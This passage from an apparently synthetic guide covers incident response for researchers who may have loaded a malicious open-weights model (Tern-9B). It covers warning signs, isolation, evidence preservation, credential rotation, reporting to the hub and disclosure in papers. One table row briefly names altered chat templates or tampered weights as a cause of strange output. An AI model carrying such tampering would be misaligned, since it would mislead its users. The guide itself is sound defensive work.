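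| Sign | Likely innocent causes | Possible malicious causes | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner warning | An ordinary function that attackers also use, or a labelled security demonstration | Code that runs during loading | Don't load the file |
| Hash mismatch | A damaged download, a newer revision, or the hash of another file | Someone replaced the file on the hub, on a mirror or in the cache | Download the pinned revision again |
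| Unexpected network request | A library looking for an update or a missing file, or sending usage statistics | Code sending out data or fetching a program | Cut the connection |
| Strange output | The wrong template, heavy quantization or unsuitable settings | An altered template or altered weights | Save the prompt and reply, and run no command from it |

If nobody has loaded the file, a scanner warning requires no emergency response. The researcher can choose a safetensors version, read the file's instructions without running them, or give up the model. In one Hugging Face discussion, *Illegal or restricted content*, a user reported a 44-byte GGUF file, then withdrew the report because the repository's description had explained that the file demonstrated a bug in llama.cpp's Python reader. Such a file can still crash a vulnerable program, even though its purpose is disclosed.

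Downloading the file again usually identifies the cause of a hash mismatch. If the second copy matches the expected hash, the first was probably damaged. If it has the same wrong hash as the first, the source is probably serving a different file, and the researcher should ask the publisher about it through a channel outside the hub. A file with only a few lines of text is often a pointer, which Git leaves in place of the weights when its large-file extension is missing.

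The destination of a network request doesn't show whether the request is harmless. *js-logger-pack Operator Turns Hugging Face into a Malware CDN and Exfiltration Backend* (Satou, 2026) reports that a malicious JavaScript package stored stolen data in private Hugging Face datasets. A better test is to run the developer's official model in a fresh container with the same software and script. If the request appears again, the software is the likely source. If it appears only with Tern-9B, the researcher should assume that code from the repository has run.

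If the output is strange, the researcher can change one thing at a time. If the problem disappears with the base model's template, the researcher can examine the lines that differ between the two templates. If it disappears at 16 bits, quantization is involved, and the researcher can quantize the official model in the same way. If the official model then gives normal answers, the fine-tuned weights are more suspect. The researcher also needs to find out whether a person or an agent ran any command in the output.

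### If code may have run

The full response is necessary if untrusted code may have run where it could reach the internet, credentials or personal files. Responding is less urgent if the code was confined to a container that passed the isolation tests. But the container described earlier deletes its files when it stops, so the researcher should freeze it with `docker pause` and decide what to save before stopping it.

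For an exposed machine, official guidance and the advice from recent cases support this order:

1. Disconnect it from every network, but leave it switched on.
2. Tell the institution's security team, and write down what happened and when.
3. Preserve the evidence.
4. Replace credentials from another machine.
5. Look for other affected machines.
6. Erase the system and rebuild it.
7. Report the model to the hub.

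Steps 3 and 4 can happen at the same time, and stolen passwords shouldn't wait for a slow disk copy.

CISA recommends capturing images of the memory and disk and logging all the evidence. No More Ransom, a project that helps ransomware victims, adds network logs to the list. Memory contents are lost when the machine is switched off. On a virtual machine, a snapshot that includes memory captures the disk at the same time. On an ordinary computer, a researcher without the right tools should leave the copying to the security team. It is also best not to kill a suspicious process, since Cornelißen warns that ending the trojan from the November GGUF files crashes Windows.

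ThreatRoundup tells people who downloaded one of the November models to delete it, but Cornelißen advises against deleting anything until someone has decided whether it is needed as evidence. A research group should keep the model file and store it offline, because it may also need the file to identify other copies. NIST notes that most malware incidents don't lead to prosecution, so the group may not need formal rules for handling evidence.

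CISA also warns that sending a malware sample to a public analysis service can alert the attacker. This matters less for a public model. HiddenLayer found that Hugging Face had already sent the files from some malicious repositories to VirusTotal. Searching such a service for the file's hash is a safer first step than uploading the file. Researchers should never upload memory or disk images, since these may contain passwords and research data.

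The researcher has to replace more than the passwords they remember typing. After the fake OpenAI release, HiddenLayer listed saved passwords, SSH keys, cloud tokens and session cookies, the small files that keep a browser logged in. A thief with a session cookie may not need a password or a second login step. Own Your Online's *Secure your devices*, advice from New Zealand's government, therefore recommends logging out of all devices and checking each account for unfamiliar activity. Email should come first, because a thief can use it to reset other passwords. For SSH, the researcher has to make a new key and remove the old public key from every server that accepts it.

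NIST warns that a superficial search for other affected machines can let an incident continue unnoticed. The search needs to cover shared storage, cluster accounts and the machines of colleagues who used the same download. Even then, finding nothing is weak evidence of safety. The fake OpenAI release started its password stealer through a scheduled task, then deleted the task about two seconds later. HiddenLayer found that this setup didn't survive a restart, so a machine could look clean the next day even though its passwords had been stolen.

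Stop! Think Fraud, a UK government campaign for the general public, suggests running antivirus software and erasing the device only if that fails. HiddenLayer recommends reinstalling straight away. Reinstalling is the better choice for a machine that has run a stranger's code, because antivirus programs missed several of the malicious files of 2026 and CISA notes that intruders often leave more than one way back in.

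Restoring from a backup can reintroduce malware. The UK National Cyber Security Centre's *Mitigating malware and ransomware attacks* advises connecting backups only to devices known to be clean and scanning them before restoring any files. The record of checks shows when the model arrived, so the researcher can choose a backup made before then. Data and reviewed source code are worth restoring, but it is safer to download Python packages and models again.

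If the machine held personal data, the institution may be legally required to report the breach. Under EU data protection law, the deadline is generally 72 hours after the institution learns of a reportable breach, so the researcher should contact the data protection officer on the first day.

### Reporting the model and tracing its copies

A useful report to the hub gives the repository's address, the commit, the file's hash and what the researcher observed, kept separate from what they suspect. If the code contacted a server, the researcher should also report it to the company hosting that server. halaali198 reported the fake Qwen2 model to both Hugging Face and Amazon, whose cloud service hosted the attacker's machine, and the copy on the hub was removed.

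Copies remain elsewhere. To find those on shared storage, the researcher can search for files of the same size in bytes and hash only the matches. This also finds renamed copies, such as those in caches and internal model collections.

A hash search misses altered copies. HiddenLayer linked the fake OpenAI release to six other repositories whose scripts had a different hash from the original's but fetched commands from the same web address. Quantized, merged and further fine-tuned versions of a model also have new hashes, so the group can find the ones it made only if it recorded which commit each came from. Anyone who has published such a version should withdraw it and tell its users why.

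### What to disclose in a publication

Readers of a paper based on Tern-9B need to know exactly which files the researcher used and how much anyone knew about their origin. A short statement can cover this:

> We used tern-lab/Tern-9B at the commit given in the appendix, which also lists the SHA-256 hash of every file. We do not know who runs the tern-lab account, and the files are unsigned. We loaded the safetensors weights without custom code, in a container with no network access or tools. The main results use the base developer's chat template, and the appendix gives results with the publisher's template.

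The paper should add the quantization type, the software versions, and the results and limits of the behavioural tests. It should also mention any check that failed, even if the cause was harmless, so that a reader who gets the same warning knows what the team found.

If the hub later disables the repository, others can no longer repeat the work. The researcher should keep the files offline and, if the licence allows, share them on request with a clear warning. If the model proves malicious after publication, the team should tell the journal and repeat the affected experiments with verified weights where possible.

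A paper about a malicious model should explain how the team examined it. In its analysis of files from the Hugging Face intrusion, for example, HiddenLayer stated that it used only publicly accessible sources, did not run anything it recovered and did not enter anyone's systems. Others can usually recognise the model from its hashes and a description of its behaviour, so the paper doesn't have to include the working code.
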